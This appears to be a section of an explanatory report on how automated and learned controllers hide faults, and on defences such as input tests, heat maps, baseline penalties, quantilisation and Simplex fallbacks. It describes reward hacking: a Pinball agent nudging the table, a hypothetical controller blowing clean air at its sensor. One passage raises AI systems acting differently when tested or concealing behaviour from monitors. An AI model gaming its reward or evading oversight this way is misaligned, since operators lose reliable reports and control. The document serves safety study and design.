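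At 3:05 a.m. the gauge stuck. The display then showed a constant level, below every alarm threshold, while the tank kept filling. The supervisors were used to waiting for the alarms, so nothing prompted them to check the tank. It began to overflow at 5:37, and more than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped. The vapour exploded shortly after 6:00, injuring over 40 people.

The tank also had a second measurement that was independent of the gauge, a switch that should have stopped the flow at a very high level. This switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. The contractor's staff seem to have thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, and they installed the switch without it, so the switch did not work.

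Comparing the tank's level with the flow of fuel would have exposed the stuck gauge, because the level in a filling tank cannot stay constant unless the tank is emptying just as fast. But the supervisors had no direct reading of the flow in that pipeline, and they did not know that it rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm when the level and the filling data disagreed. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reports that the installed version could already compare a tank's intended and actual movement, but that nobody appears to have set this up correctly for this tank. The two accounts may refer to different features. On either account, the depot had the information needed to detect the fault but no working alarm that used it.

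### Feedback compensates for the fault

A controller that holds a sensor reading at a target will keep doing so when the sensor is wrong. Suppose a station's controller adjusts the fans to keep the carbon dioxide reading on the platform at 800 parts per million (ppm), but each month the sensor drifts so that it reads another 20 ppm too low. The reading stays at 800 ppm while the actual concentration rises by 20 ppm a month.

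| Month | Reading (ppm) | True level (ppm) | Fan flow (m³/h) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 800 | 800 | 50,000 |
| 6 | 800 | 920 | 38,000 |
| 12 | 800 | 1,040 | 31,000 |

The display never changes. The only sign of the fault is that the fans run more slowly. Fan power falls roughly with the cube of the flow, so by the end of the year the fans use about three-quarters less electricity, which an operator could easily mistake for a success. If engineers then trained a new controller on the year's records, it would learn that 31,000 cubic metres an hour is enough for a full platform.

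Feedback can also hide an equipment fault. If fans lose 5% of their original capacity each year and the station never needs more than 60% of it, the controller runs them harder and air quality stays the same for eight years. In the ninth year, even full speed is not enough at peak times, and the air gets worse. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure, so that people notice the trend only when it is beyond control.

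Researchers have studied this kind of masking in the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant used as a standard test for fault detection. *Fault Detection and Identification using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) divides the plant's faults into three groups. The control system compensates well for "controllable" faults, so they have little effect on the process. "Uncontrollable" faults require an operator to step in. "Back-to-control" faults fall between the two. They disturb the plant at first, and then the process measurements return to normal, but some of the settings that the controller adjusts stay outside their normal range.

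One fault in this simulation is a sudden change in the temperature of the condenser's cooling water. According to *A Generalized Probabilistic Monitoring Model with Both Random and Sequential Data* (2022), the fault begins at the 161st sample and control performance has fully recovered after the 350th, about nine and a half hours later at one sample every three minutes. An operator starting a shift the next day who checked only how well the plant was meeting its targets would find nothing wrong.

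Some faults leave even less trace. *Deep Compression of Neural Networks for Fault Detection* (2021) follows a common practice of excluding three of the plant's 20 faults because they cause no observable change in the mean or variance of the data. One of the three is a sticking valve for the condenser's cooling water. The fault may do no harm while the valve hardly needs to move, but it could matter a great deal if conditions changed. Excluding the three faults also makes published detection rates higher than they would be with all 20 included.

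An engineer cannot always switch a controller off to see what fault it is compensating for. The Tennessee Eastman plant, for example, is unstable without control, so *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) instead adds a small test signal to one of the controller's targets. It argues that a controller keeps some variables near their targets by substantially changing how the plant's inputs and outputs relate to each other. If so, the evidence of a fault is in those relationships, and a screen that shows one reading at a time would not show it.

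There is less evidence from buildings, but it is similar. *Self Correcting HVAC Controls* (2009) reports laboratory tests on heating and ventilation equipment with biased temperature and humidity sensors. The software could correct these faults automatically, but under some conditions watching the equipment run might not be enough to detect a fault. The software also sometimes identified the wrong component as faulty, mainly because the dampers leaked when fully closed.

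A sensor can drift without doing noticeable damage. In *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing*, Saad Saoud (2026) simulated 20 zones over 30 days. The controller increased a zone's ventilation by 80% whenever that zone's sensor read 1,000 ppm of carbon dioxide or more, and it was compared with an ideal controller that used the true concentration. The two made different decisions 2.59% of the time with normal drift and 7.00% of the time with eight times as much, yet average air quality, energy use and comfort hardly changed.

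Two features of the simulation help explain this reassuring result. The drift was equally likely to go up or down, so needless boosts and missed boosts nearly cancelled out (1.31% and 1.29% of decisions with normal drift). The boost also had a limited effect. Zones spent 48.2% of the time above 1,000 ppm without it, and 41.3% under the ideal controller. Errors from a sensor that always drifts the same way, like the one in the table above, would not cancel. Saad Saoud stresses that the model does not represent any real building.

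### Averages and delays

The averages in that simulation could also hide a neglected zone. Suppose one of the 20 sensors always reads so low that its zone gets no extra ventilation all month, while the other 19 zones get ideal control. If every zone resembles the average, Saad Saoud's figures imply the following changes for the whole building.

| Measure | Change in the building's average | Saad Saoud's threshold for a material difference |
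| --- | --- | --- |
| Time above 1,000 ppm | 0.35 percentage points | 2 percentage points |
| Comfort score (out of 100) | 0.55 points | 1 point |
| Decisions that differ from the ideal | About 2 percentage points | 10 percentage points |

The people in that zone get no benefit from the controller, but none of the three averages crosses its threshold. The comfort score would cross its threshold if two zones were neglected, or about 20 in a building with 200 zones.

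Researchers have measured this effect in the medical-cost algorithm and Twitter's ranking. For roads and buildings, the evidence is mostly arithmetic like that in the table, because few published trials report results by street or room.

A trial can also end before the harm begins. In another invented case, a fan motor lasts for 50,000 starts. Under the old rules, it starts 6 times a day and lasts almost 23 years. A learned controller saves energy by starting it 24 times a day, which shortens its life to less than 6 years. After a one-year trial, the motor has used up less than a fifth of its life and still runs normally, so the trial report includes only the energy saving. If the operator then installs the controller at every station at once, the motors will start to fail at about the same time.

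The designers of the power-network competitions anticipated this kind of wear when they limited how often a controller could switch the same line. The agent that cut down its whole simulated forest is another example of delayed harm. But no published account describes slow damage by a learned controller in a real plant, and trials lasting a few months would probably miss it.

### People stop checking what has worked

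Operators are least likely to check a controller that has worked well for a long time. Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" discusses industrial plants and aircraft where designers had automated most of the work and left a person to watch for failures. It cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention on a source of information for more than about half an hour if very little happened there. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

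She also argued that the monitoring task may be impossible in principle. Engineers install automatic control because it can weigh more factors than a person can, and do so faster. An operator therefore cannot check each decision as it happens, only judge whether it seems acceptable. BCOOLER, for example, considered up to 100,000 combinations of settings every five minutes. A controller that relies on a proxy cue makes acceptable decisions as long as the cue still matches what it stands for, so an attentive operator would have no reason to object.

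Lack of practice also makes faults harder to recognise. Operators gradually lose their feel for how a plant responds when they stop running it by hand and only watch it. If they then take over and the plant behaves oddly, they may struggle to tell whether the plant is at fault or they have misjudged the controls.

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published experimental evidence of this complacency. They compared automation whose reliability stayed constant with automation whose reliability varied. After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at detecting failures when reliability was constant. But when monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently under both conditions.

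The result for people who only monitored seems to conflict with the half-hour limit that Bainbridge describes, possibly because an experiment needs enough failures to measure, so they happen fairly often. In a station where the fans fail once in ten years, a person with nothing else to do would probably not stay as alert as the participants did. Control-room staff also usually have other duties, so the condition in which participants became complacent is the closer match.

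*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, finds complacency in both novices and experts and concludes that simple practice cannot overcome it. It also describes automation bias, in which people miss problems that a decision aid fails to report, or act on its wrong advice. Automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and training and instructions do not prevent it.

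Organisations can reduce their checks deliberately, for reasons that seem sensible each time. Suppose an operator measures the air in a station by hand every week during the controller's first year, finds nothing wrong, and halves the number of checks after each clean year. By the fifth year, there are about three checks a year. If a fault then appears at a random time, the next check comes an average of 56 days later, compared with less than 4 days in the first year.

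Staff at Buncefield had got used to a tank gauge that kept sticking. It had stuck 14 times since the end of August, about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again, and sometimes called in the contractor. They did not record these failures consistently, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck. Some supervisors clearly had doubts. One asked for a backup to the high-level switch, and they brought an alarm clock into the control room, partly to remind them when a tank was nearly full.

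Having two safeguards may have made the danger harder to see. The COMAH Competent Authority found that the gauge was unreliable and the switch was often inoperative, and that each fault made the depot more dependent on the other device. Anyone who knew about only one fault could believe that the other device would prevent an overflow.

### Too many alarms

People cannot watch a quiet display for long, so designers rely on alarms instead. Bainbridge considered alarms necessary, but warned that a mass of flashing red lights confuses operators, and asked who would notice if the alarm system stopped working. At Buncefield, members of the public and tanker drivers were the first to notice the cloud of vapour.

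Even a fairly accurate detector can produce too many alarms if faults are rare. Suppose software checks a station every three minutes, as in the Tennessee Eastman data, and wrongly reports a fault in 1% of checks under normal conditions. The software would raise about 5 false alarms a day, or 1,750 a year. If the station has one real fault a year, an operator who investigates every alarm will find nothing almost every time. A control room that supervises 20 such stations would get nearly 100 false alarms a day.

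The operator can make the software less sensitive, but it will then miss small deviations, which may be the only visible sign of a fault that feedback is compensating for. The Washington Metro's control centre received about 8,000 track-circuit alarms in a normal week, or one every 76 seconds. Reading them at 30 seconds each would have taken one person 67 hours a week. Clearing unanswered alarms automatically kept the screen usable but also removed the warnings about dangerous circuits.

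*Starfish* also contains a case unrelated to the subway. The crew of a deep-sea station have switched off the alarm that reports a death, because a dead colleague's transmitter would keep it sounding until the battery ran out. The alarm would presumably stay silent if someone else died.

### Which conditions apply to learned controllers

The evidence on feedback, complacency and alarms comes almost entirely from systems without learned controllers. It should still apply to them, because a learned controller in a plant uses the same kinds of sensors and works under the same kinds of operators. Masking might even be worse, because a controller that adjusts twelve settings at once has more ways to compensate for a fault than a loop that adjusts only one, and each setting would show less sign of the fault. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens.

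The formula for rare separations is sound, but the rate is uncertain because an operator who doesn't know which cue the controller relies on cannot estimate how often that cue fails. The once-in-ten-years figure is only an illustration, and a cue such as a shopkeeper's opening hours might fail every summer.

More speculatively, a very capable system might behave differently when it recognises a test, or training against a monitor might teach it to conceal what the monitor looks for. METR's 2026 finding that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its evaluation environment makes the first possibility more plausible.

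### The subway station as a worked case

In *Starfish*, a submersible pilot and his passenger piece together the subway anecdote about ten years after the event. The anecdote is short, so much of any explanation has to be inferred.

| Condition | What the novel states | What has to be inferred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rare separation | The controller had a perfect record until the day it failed to start the fans | The clock had never before been out of action when a train arrived |
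| Shared measure | Nothing | What the operators monitored, if anything |
| Masking by feedback | The controller watched the clock, and not heat, movement or carbon dioxide | Feedback from the air played no part, so it masked nothing |
| Averages or delay | People suffocated at one station after getting off a train | The harm was not gradual, though a good record across the network may have reassured the operators |
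| Complacency | Everyone assumed that the controller had learned an obvious cue | The good record discouraged people from testing that assumption |
| Too many alarms | Nothing | Whether the station had any air-quality alarm |
| Concealment | Nothing | No reason to suspect it |

The separation was rare and the assumption was untested, which is enough to explain why nobody found the fault. A separate air monitor would not have revealed it in advance because, until the clock failed, the air was good whenever a train arrived. That day, it could have warned the staff that the fans were off, perhaps in time to stop the train from entering the station. If the fault had instead been in the proxy objective, the air might have been worsening for some time, and a separate monitor could have exposed the fault before anyone was hurt.

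The pilot responds to the story by saying that engineers have since debugged these controllers, and that one has run the craft that picks up his submersible for most of a year without a mistake. Suppose he initially thought there was a 50% chance that this controller relied on a cue that fails once in ten years, and a 50% chance that it had no such fault. Even a full year without a failure should have lowered his estimate of the chance of a fault only to 47.5%.

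## Which tests and design measures reduce the risk, and what do they cost?

An engineer who suspects that a controller relies on a clock can give a copy of the controller the wrong time and see what fan speed it chooses, which takes seconds, instead of waiting years for the clock to stop.

### Changing one input at a time

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of this kind on a system that recognised objects in photographs. The system was very accurate on a standard collection of 9,963 images, but about a fifth of the horse pictures had a line of text in a corner naming their source. When this tag was cut out, the system's confidence that the picture showed a horse fell sharply. When the tag was pasted onto a picture of a Ferrari, the system's answer changed from "car" to "horse". Removing the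 tag from horse pictures barely changed the output of a neural network of similar accuracy.

Suppose a ventilation controller receives the time, a camera image of the platform, a carbon dioxide reading and its own last fan speed. An engineer can replay recorded inputs through a copy of the controller, changing one input each time.

| Situation given to the controller | Sound choice of fan speed | What another choice would show |
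| --- | --- | --- |
| Full platform, clock changed to 3 a.m. | High | It lets the clock overrule the crowd |
| Empty platform, clock changed to 8 a.m. | Low, or slightly raised in anticipation | It runs the fans by the clock |
| Full platform, kiosk edited to look closed | High | It relies on the kiosk |
| Full platform, last fan speed changed to low | High | It repeats its last action |
| Empty platform, carbon dioxide raised to 1,500 ppm | High | It ignores the air |
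| Platform fills up, carbon dioxide reading frozen | High | It trusts a stuck sensor over the crowd |

The computing costs almost nothing, and no passenger is at risk. Most of the expense is the engineers' time, because they have to decide what a sound controller would do in each situation.

Tests that change one input at a time can miss a cue the controller relies on if other inputs can substitute for it. Suppose the controller runs the fans fast whenever at least two of the clock, the kiosk and the escalator motor indicate a busy period. When all three do, changing any one of them doesn't affect the fan speed. But a power cut that stopped both the clock and the escalator would turn the fans down on a full platform. Testing every combination quickly becomes laborious, since 50 inputs make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. Testing only groups of inputs that could fail together, such as those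 on the same power supply, is more practical.

The tests also miss cues that nobody thought of. The controller in *Starfish* relied on seeing a clock, so there may have been no separate clock input to switch off. To test for this, an engineer would have had to notice the clock in the picture.

A controller may respond strangely to a full platform at 3 a.m. only because that situation never occurred in training. This hardly matters for situations that could really happen, since a controller that fails when a night train is delayed needs fixing whatever the reason. It matters more for impossible inputs, such as an image with a grey rectangle where the kiosk should be.

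Once a test has shown that the controller relies on a cue, the engineer can retrain it in a simulator that varies what used to be constant, for example by setting the clock at random. A little variation can be enough, as in CoinRun, but the mouse in the maze needed much more. A controller trained with a random clock can't learn to use the time of day to predict the rush, so it may start the fans late. In the earlier example of an unventilated platform with 1,000 passengers, carbon dioxide rose by about 940 ppm an hour. If the controller started the fans ten minutes late, it would rise by about 160 ppm before they came on.

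The operator can keep most of the benefit by letting the clock raise the fan speed but never lower it. One rule calculates a speed from the time, another from the air and the crowd, and the fans run at whichever is higher. A clock stuck at 8 a.m. then wastes electricity, while one stuck at 3 a.m. only makes the fans speed up late.

### Inspecting what a controller relies on

Inspection methods can suggest which inputs to test. Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through a network and divides its output f(x) among the inputs so that

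R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = f(x),

where each R is one input's share. If a controller set the fans to 80% and the method assigned 60 of those points to the clock, 15 to the crowd and 5 to carbon dioxide, the engineer would test the clock first. For a photograph, the shares form a heat map. The maps for horse pictures led the researchers to the source tag, which people had overlooked because nobody normally reads through a whole dataset.

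Heat maps can also expose reward hacking. A network that played the Atari game Pinball outscored human players, but its heat maps showed that it ignored the flippers. It had learned to nudge the table so that the ball repeatedly passed over a high-scoring switch. A real pinball table would have ended the game after a few strong nudges.

Having experts read heat maps one at a time is slow and expensive, so Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote software that groups similar maps. It sorted the horse pictures into four groups: those recognised by the horse and rider, those recognised by hurdles and other surroundings, and two in which the system had used the tag. It also revealed that the network that had ignored the tag recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make each image square, which for aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. People had already inspected that network's maps for all 20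 kinds of object without noticing this fault.

A heat map shows where a network responds but not what it responds to. A bright patch at the edge of the platform could mean passengers or the kiosk's shadow. The maps can help find possible faults, but confirming a fault or ruling it out takes an input test, such as cutting out the tag. The evidence also comes from photographs and games. In CoinRun, the critic and the actor had learned different goals, so a map of one could have misled an engineer about the other. Inspection doesn't reduce performance unless it leads the engineer to choose a simpler model. Lapuschkin and colleagues note that many scientists prefer linear models, whose weights anyone can read, and accept poorer predictions.

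### An outcome measure kept out of training

A controller can still pursue the wrong objective after an engineer removes every proxy cue. To detect this, the operator needs a measurement of air quality or passengers' health that was not used in training.

That measurement can fail in the same way as the original proxy if training also optimises it. In a language-model experiment in *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan used a large reward model as the measure of true performance and a smaller one as the proxy. They intended the large model to be more robust. But a policy trained on it could hack it too, given enough optimisation pressure, so they left that comparison out of their results.

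Engineers can also make an independent measure less reliable by using it to choose between controllers, even if they never train on it. Suppose they retrain a controller 20 times and keep the version with the best independent score. If half the variance in that score is noise, the regressional formula gives the chosen version an average score of 2.64 but an average true value of 1.32. Measuring the chosen version again would correct the estimate.

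More frequent checks take more work but are more likely to catch a problem. If the air is bad on a random 1% of days, a weekly check with a hand-held instrument has a 41% chance of catching a bad day within a year, and a daily check has a 97% chance. A permanent second sensor would do better but needs its own maintenance. Its errors must also be independent of the training sensor's, so it should not be placed in the same draught.

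The second measurement is also a proxy, because no instrument measures everything that passengers need. It is still worth having if it fails in different circumstances from the first.

### Penalties for leaving the baseline

Engineers can limit how far training takes the controller from a baseline policy, such as the operators' existing routine. Early stopping does this by limiting the amount of training. The method in *Correlated Proxies* subtracts a penalty from the score for each departure from the baseline's normal behavior.

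Designers usually choose a proxy by imagining ordinary operation and picking a score that goes with good results there. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes in ordinary traffic, because drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan therefore define reward hacking as a fall below the baseline's true reward, but only for proxies that correlate with the true reward under the baseline. Below, r is that correlation, calculated over the situations and actions that occur under the baseline.

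They prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)),

where both gains are relative to the baseline, in units of the baseline's standard deviations. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the controller changes the share of time spent in each combination of state and action:

χ² = Σ (new share − old share)² / (old share).

The proof splits the proxy into r times the true reward and a remainder that the true reward does not explain. When both rewards are scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the baseline, the remainder has variance 1 − r². Changing the policy can shift the remainder's average by at most √((1 − r²)χ²), so any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

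In a hypothetical station, the proxy counts the minutes when a sensor reports good air. Under the baseline, that is 20% of the time, and r is 0.8. A learned controller raises it to 40%, either by ventilating the platform or by blowing clean air at the sensor. The baseline blows clean air at the sensor only rarely and by accident.

| Source of the extra good readings | KL divergence (nats) | χ² | Least possible change in true reward |
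| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More of the baseline's ordinary good minutes | 0.10 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| Air blown at the sensor (baseline: 1 minute in 10,000) | 1.35 | 400 | −14.4 |
| Air blown at the sensor (baseline: 1 minute in a million) | 2.27 | 40,000 | −149 |

The proxy rises by the same amount in each row, but the theorem guarantees an improvement only in the first. The table also shows why the researchers prefer χ² to the KL divergence common in language-model training. Making the trick a hundred times rarer in the baseline multiplies χ² by 100 but does not even double the KL divergence. In the earlier example of catastrophic Goodhart, a policy with a KL divergence of only 0.00015 nats would have a χ² of about 100. (The theorem itself does not cover that case, because the errors have infinite variance and so no correlation.)

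The penalty has to cover the states the controller reaches as well as its actions. Suppose the fans have a standby mode that lasts eight hours once it starts. While the fans are running, the baseline starts standby in one minute out of 10,000, and the learned controller in one out of 100. Averaged over all minutes, the KL divergence between the two policies' choices is only 0.006 nats. But the fans spend 83% of their time on standby under the learned controller, compared with 5% under the baseline, and the KL divergence between the two distributions of states is 2.1 nats.

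Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern with a simulated diabetes patient. A controller that usually gave slightly less insulin than the baseline let glucose drift far outside the healthy range. They also prove that for almost any penalty based only on actions, there is some environment where the controller can still do worse than the baseline. For an ordinary chatbot that answers a single prompt, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent.

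They tested the penalties on three of the simulations from Pan and colleagues, on a chatbot, and on a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. The robot's proxy gives it extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. In the glucose task, the proxy favours saving money on insulin and the true reward is the patient's health, the reverse of their roles in the earlier study. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands. Higher (less negative) values are better.

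| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
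| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every controller ended far below its baseline. With the χ² penalty on states and actions, controllers in the traffic and glucose tasks achieved about 84% and 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward, but those in the pandemic task achieved only 11%. Staying near a modest baseline ruled out most of the possible improvement in that task. A KL penalty on states alone raised the pandemic figure to 21%, but its traffic results varied so widely that at least one run must have failed badly.

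These figures overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice, because the researchers report each one at the strength that gave the best true reward. An operator would have to choose the strength without seeing the true reward. In theory, the strength should be the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²), and an operator could estimate r by measuring the true objective for a few weeks under the baseline. Penalties based on states and actions also worked over a wider range of strengths than those based on actions alone. Nobody can calculate these divergences directly for a large system, so the method trains a second network to distinguish the controller's behaviour from the baseline's and uses its output as the penalty, which adds to the computation needed for training.

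Laidlaw and colleagues show that the guarantee can be empty by constructing cases in which some policy is better than the baseline on both rewards, yet no policy makes the right-hand side of the formula positive. They reply that an operator who follows the formula would at worst stay with the baseline, which is a satisfactory answer where the baseline is safe. The method also compares only what the state description includes, so if the description contains the sensor's reading but not the actual air, the method cannot detect drift in the air. As with the brake-light rule, staying close to the baseline gives little protection against proxy cues.

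*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) replaces the penalty with training against an adversarially chosen reward, so the controller must do well in the worst case. The paper reports better worst-case performance and more stable training than the earlier method. The drawback is similar to that of Karwowski and colleagues' pessimistic stopping rule: the controller gives up some performance whenever the true reward is more favorable than the worst case.

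### Sampling from the baseline's best actions

Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed at MIRI, limits optimisation without a penalty term. A quantiliser ranks the actions of a baseline policy by their proxy score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random, in proportion to how often the baseline chooses them. With q = 1 it imitates the baseline, and as q shrinks it gets closer to always choosing the highest-scoring action.

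A quantilizer keeps only a fraction q of its baseline distribution of actions, so each remaining action becomes at most 1/q times as likely as before. If actions can cause harm that the score leaves out, and none has an unscored benefit, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it was under the baseline. For q = 0.1 that is a factor of 10, as MIRI explains in its summary of Taylor's paper.

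Suppose an operator has records of 1,000 daily fan plans, each used once, whose scores follow a standard normal distribution. The top-scoring plan got its score by blowing clean air at the sensor, which causes a hidden loss of 50. The other scores are accurate.

| Choice of plan | Average score | Expected hidden cost | Expected true value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any plan (q = 1) | 0.0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
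| Best half (q = 0.5) | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Best tenth (q = 0.1) | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Best hundredth (q = 0.01) | 2.6 | 5 | −2.4 |
| Top plan only | 3.2 | 50 | −46.8 |

With q = 0.1, the operator gets more than half of the highest available score, and the hidden cost rises from 0.05 to 0.5, which is exactly the limit. If the hidden cost were 500, the same q would be worse than picking a plan at random. The right q therefore depends on the hidden cost, which the operator by definition has not measured.

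Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when the guarantee applies, treating true performance as the proxy score plus a hidden part. If the hidden part is never positive and averages at least −k under the baseline, a quantiliser's true performance is at least its expected score minus k/q, and no other method offers a better guarantee. If hidden losses are limited but hidden benefits are not, either imitating the baseline or maximising the score gives a better guarantee than quantilising. If both are unlimited, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

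A quantiliser discards low-scoring actions, so it can lose benefits that the score omits. Suppose that on a few days in the records, staff ran the fans at full power for hours to clear smoke. A score that penalises energy use would rank those days near the bottom, and the quantiliser would never choose them. *When to use quantilization* therefore requires that the system not make large benefits omitted from the score less frequent. An operator could meet this condition by leaving emergencies to a separate rule.

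Carey also tested quantilisers on three games with misleading scores. In a driving task, the score rewarded being far to the right instead of reaching the finish. A hopping robot's score rewarded leaning forward, and a pinball player's score did not account for a ban on trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three games, quantilisers did better on the true reward than agents trained to maximise the score. Only the hopping-robot quantiliser with q = 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation. Quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only game where the theory gave a guarantee. Carey notes that the trained networks only approximated true quantilisers and learned from a limited number of demonstrations.

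Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 that chooses afresh every five minutes could make a particular sequence of three bad choices 1,000 times as likely as under the baseline. MIRI's summary says ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. Choosing a plan for a whole day at once, as in the example, limits the increase to a factor of 10, but the quantiliser then cannot change the plan if a train is delayed.

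A writer at Forethought, replying to a reader's comment, said that how to train a quantiliser is an open problem. This difficulty applies to large networks, but an operator with a list of old fan plans can sort it and draw one without training anything.

### Hard limits

Hard limits restrict what a controller may do, whatever its objective or cues. *Correlated Proxies* argues that training under such constraints merely shifts the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints. This is partly true. BCOOLER's engineers found that building managers could not list every unacceptable situation in advance. But they also found that it was easier to state a limit than to set a penalty for breaking it.

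The most reliable limits don't depend on any sensor. Suppose the controller in the earlier hypothetical station, whose fans move 100,000 cubic metres of air an hour at full speed, is never allowed to run them below 40% of that flow. Even with 1,000 passengers on the platform, carbon dioxide would then settle at about 900 ppm, regardless of the controller's estimate of the time. Fan power falls roughly with the cube of the flow, so 40% of the flow takes about 6% of full power. If the fans draw 100 kilowatts at full speed, the limit adds at most 6.4 kilowatts while the station is empty. A limit of 80% would add up to 51 kilowatts and leave the learned controller little range to adjust.

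The same limit would be wrong in a fire if moving air carried smoke towards passengers. A limit that is safe in ordinary operation therefore needs an exception, and someone has to decide which signal triggers it. The controller may also settle at the edge of its allowed range, as BCOOLER did with its water temperature, so the limit needs a margin in case the assumptions behind it are wrong.

### A simple controller in reserve

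The Simplex architecture combines a simple, verified controller with a complicated one that nobody can fully verify. A decision module monitors the system and switches to the simple controller before the complicated one can cause a dangerous state.

Sha explains the principle with sorting programs in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. A fast program that might contain errors sorts a list, but it cannot add, delete or alter items. A verified checker then checks whether the result is in order. If it is not, or if the fast program takes too long, a slow but verified program sorts the list, so the final result is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

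A decision module can check where a command would take a physical plant, even though it may be impossible to check whether the command is correct. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might make the system unstable and allow the rest. His example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight software is complex and performs well over a wide range of conditions, while its secondary software uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which have more than 25 years of service. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary software can stabilise. The drawback is that the better controller may not use abilities that would take the system into states from which the simpler one could not recover.

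The module has to switch to the simple controller early enough to keep the reading below the limit. Suppose carbon dioxide on a platform must stay below 1,500 ppm and can rise by 16 ppm a minute. The module checks the reading every five minutes and the fans need two minutes to reach full speed, so it has to switch at about 1,390 ppm. If a stopped train could double the crowd, and with it the rate of rise, the module has to switch at about 1,280 ppm. An earlier switch is safer, but the simple controller then runs more of the time, which reduces the energy savings.

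This protection fails if the module judges the boundary by a faulty sensor. The drifting sensor from the earlier example reads 240 ppm too low after a year, so the module would switch at an actual level of about 1,630 ppm, already above the limit. If the sensor stuck at 800 ppm, the module would never switch to the simple controller, even though that controller was working. In *Starfish*, a backup controller that relied on the same clock would also have left the fans off.

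Sha's guarantee holds "under a given fault model", meaning a list of faults that the designers have considered, so it covers a wrong reading only if it is on that list. A second sensor for the module helps, but less than multiplying the two fault rates suggests. If each sensor is independently faulty 1% of the time, both are faulty 0.01% of the time. If one fault in ten comes from a shared cause, such as dust or a bad calibration kit, that figure rises to about 0.11%. A different kind of measurement, such as airflow in the duct combined with a passenger count, is therefore better for the module.

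*RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) is one of two later designs that relax the original requirements. It adds an uncertainty monitor, so either the monitor or the usual boundary can trigger the switch, and it uses a fallback controller built to tolerate faults. The paper shows that the design can handle a class of software and physical failures. In a station, a comparable monitor might predict the carbon dioxide level from the crowd and the airflow, and trigger the switch when the measured level doesn't match the prediction.

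The original Simplex design also requires engineers to trust both the decision module and the simple controller. Mehmood et al. (2021) removed the need to verify the simple controller. In their design, the controller supplies a sequence of future commands, which the system stores as a fallback. The decision module must still determine correctly whether the stored commands are safe.

A fallback that almost never runs can break without anyone noticing, like the high-level switch at Buncefield. Using it regularly helps catch such faults. If the learned controller saves 10% of a station's energy, running the simple fallback controller every tenth day lowers the average saving to 9%. These runs also keep operators in practice and provide a regular comparison between the two controllers.

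### Standards for AI in safety-related control

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) describes risk factors and methods for AI inside a safety function, AI used to design safety functions, and conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control. A Simplex system with a conventional decision module and reserve controller would fall under the last category. Because the document is a technical report, it does not set requirements.

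The ISO/IEC 22440 series of technical specifications is intended to go further. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a new project in May 2024 and has proposed another part with guidance on methods and architectures. The part with worked examples was still a committee draft in April 2026, when ISO/IEC closed a round of voting and comments on it.

Separating conventional safety functions from the learned controller could make certification cheaper, because an assessor could examine a simple override by established methods without explaining the network. The assessor would still have to check whether the override measures the right quantity and has its own sensor.
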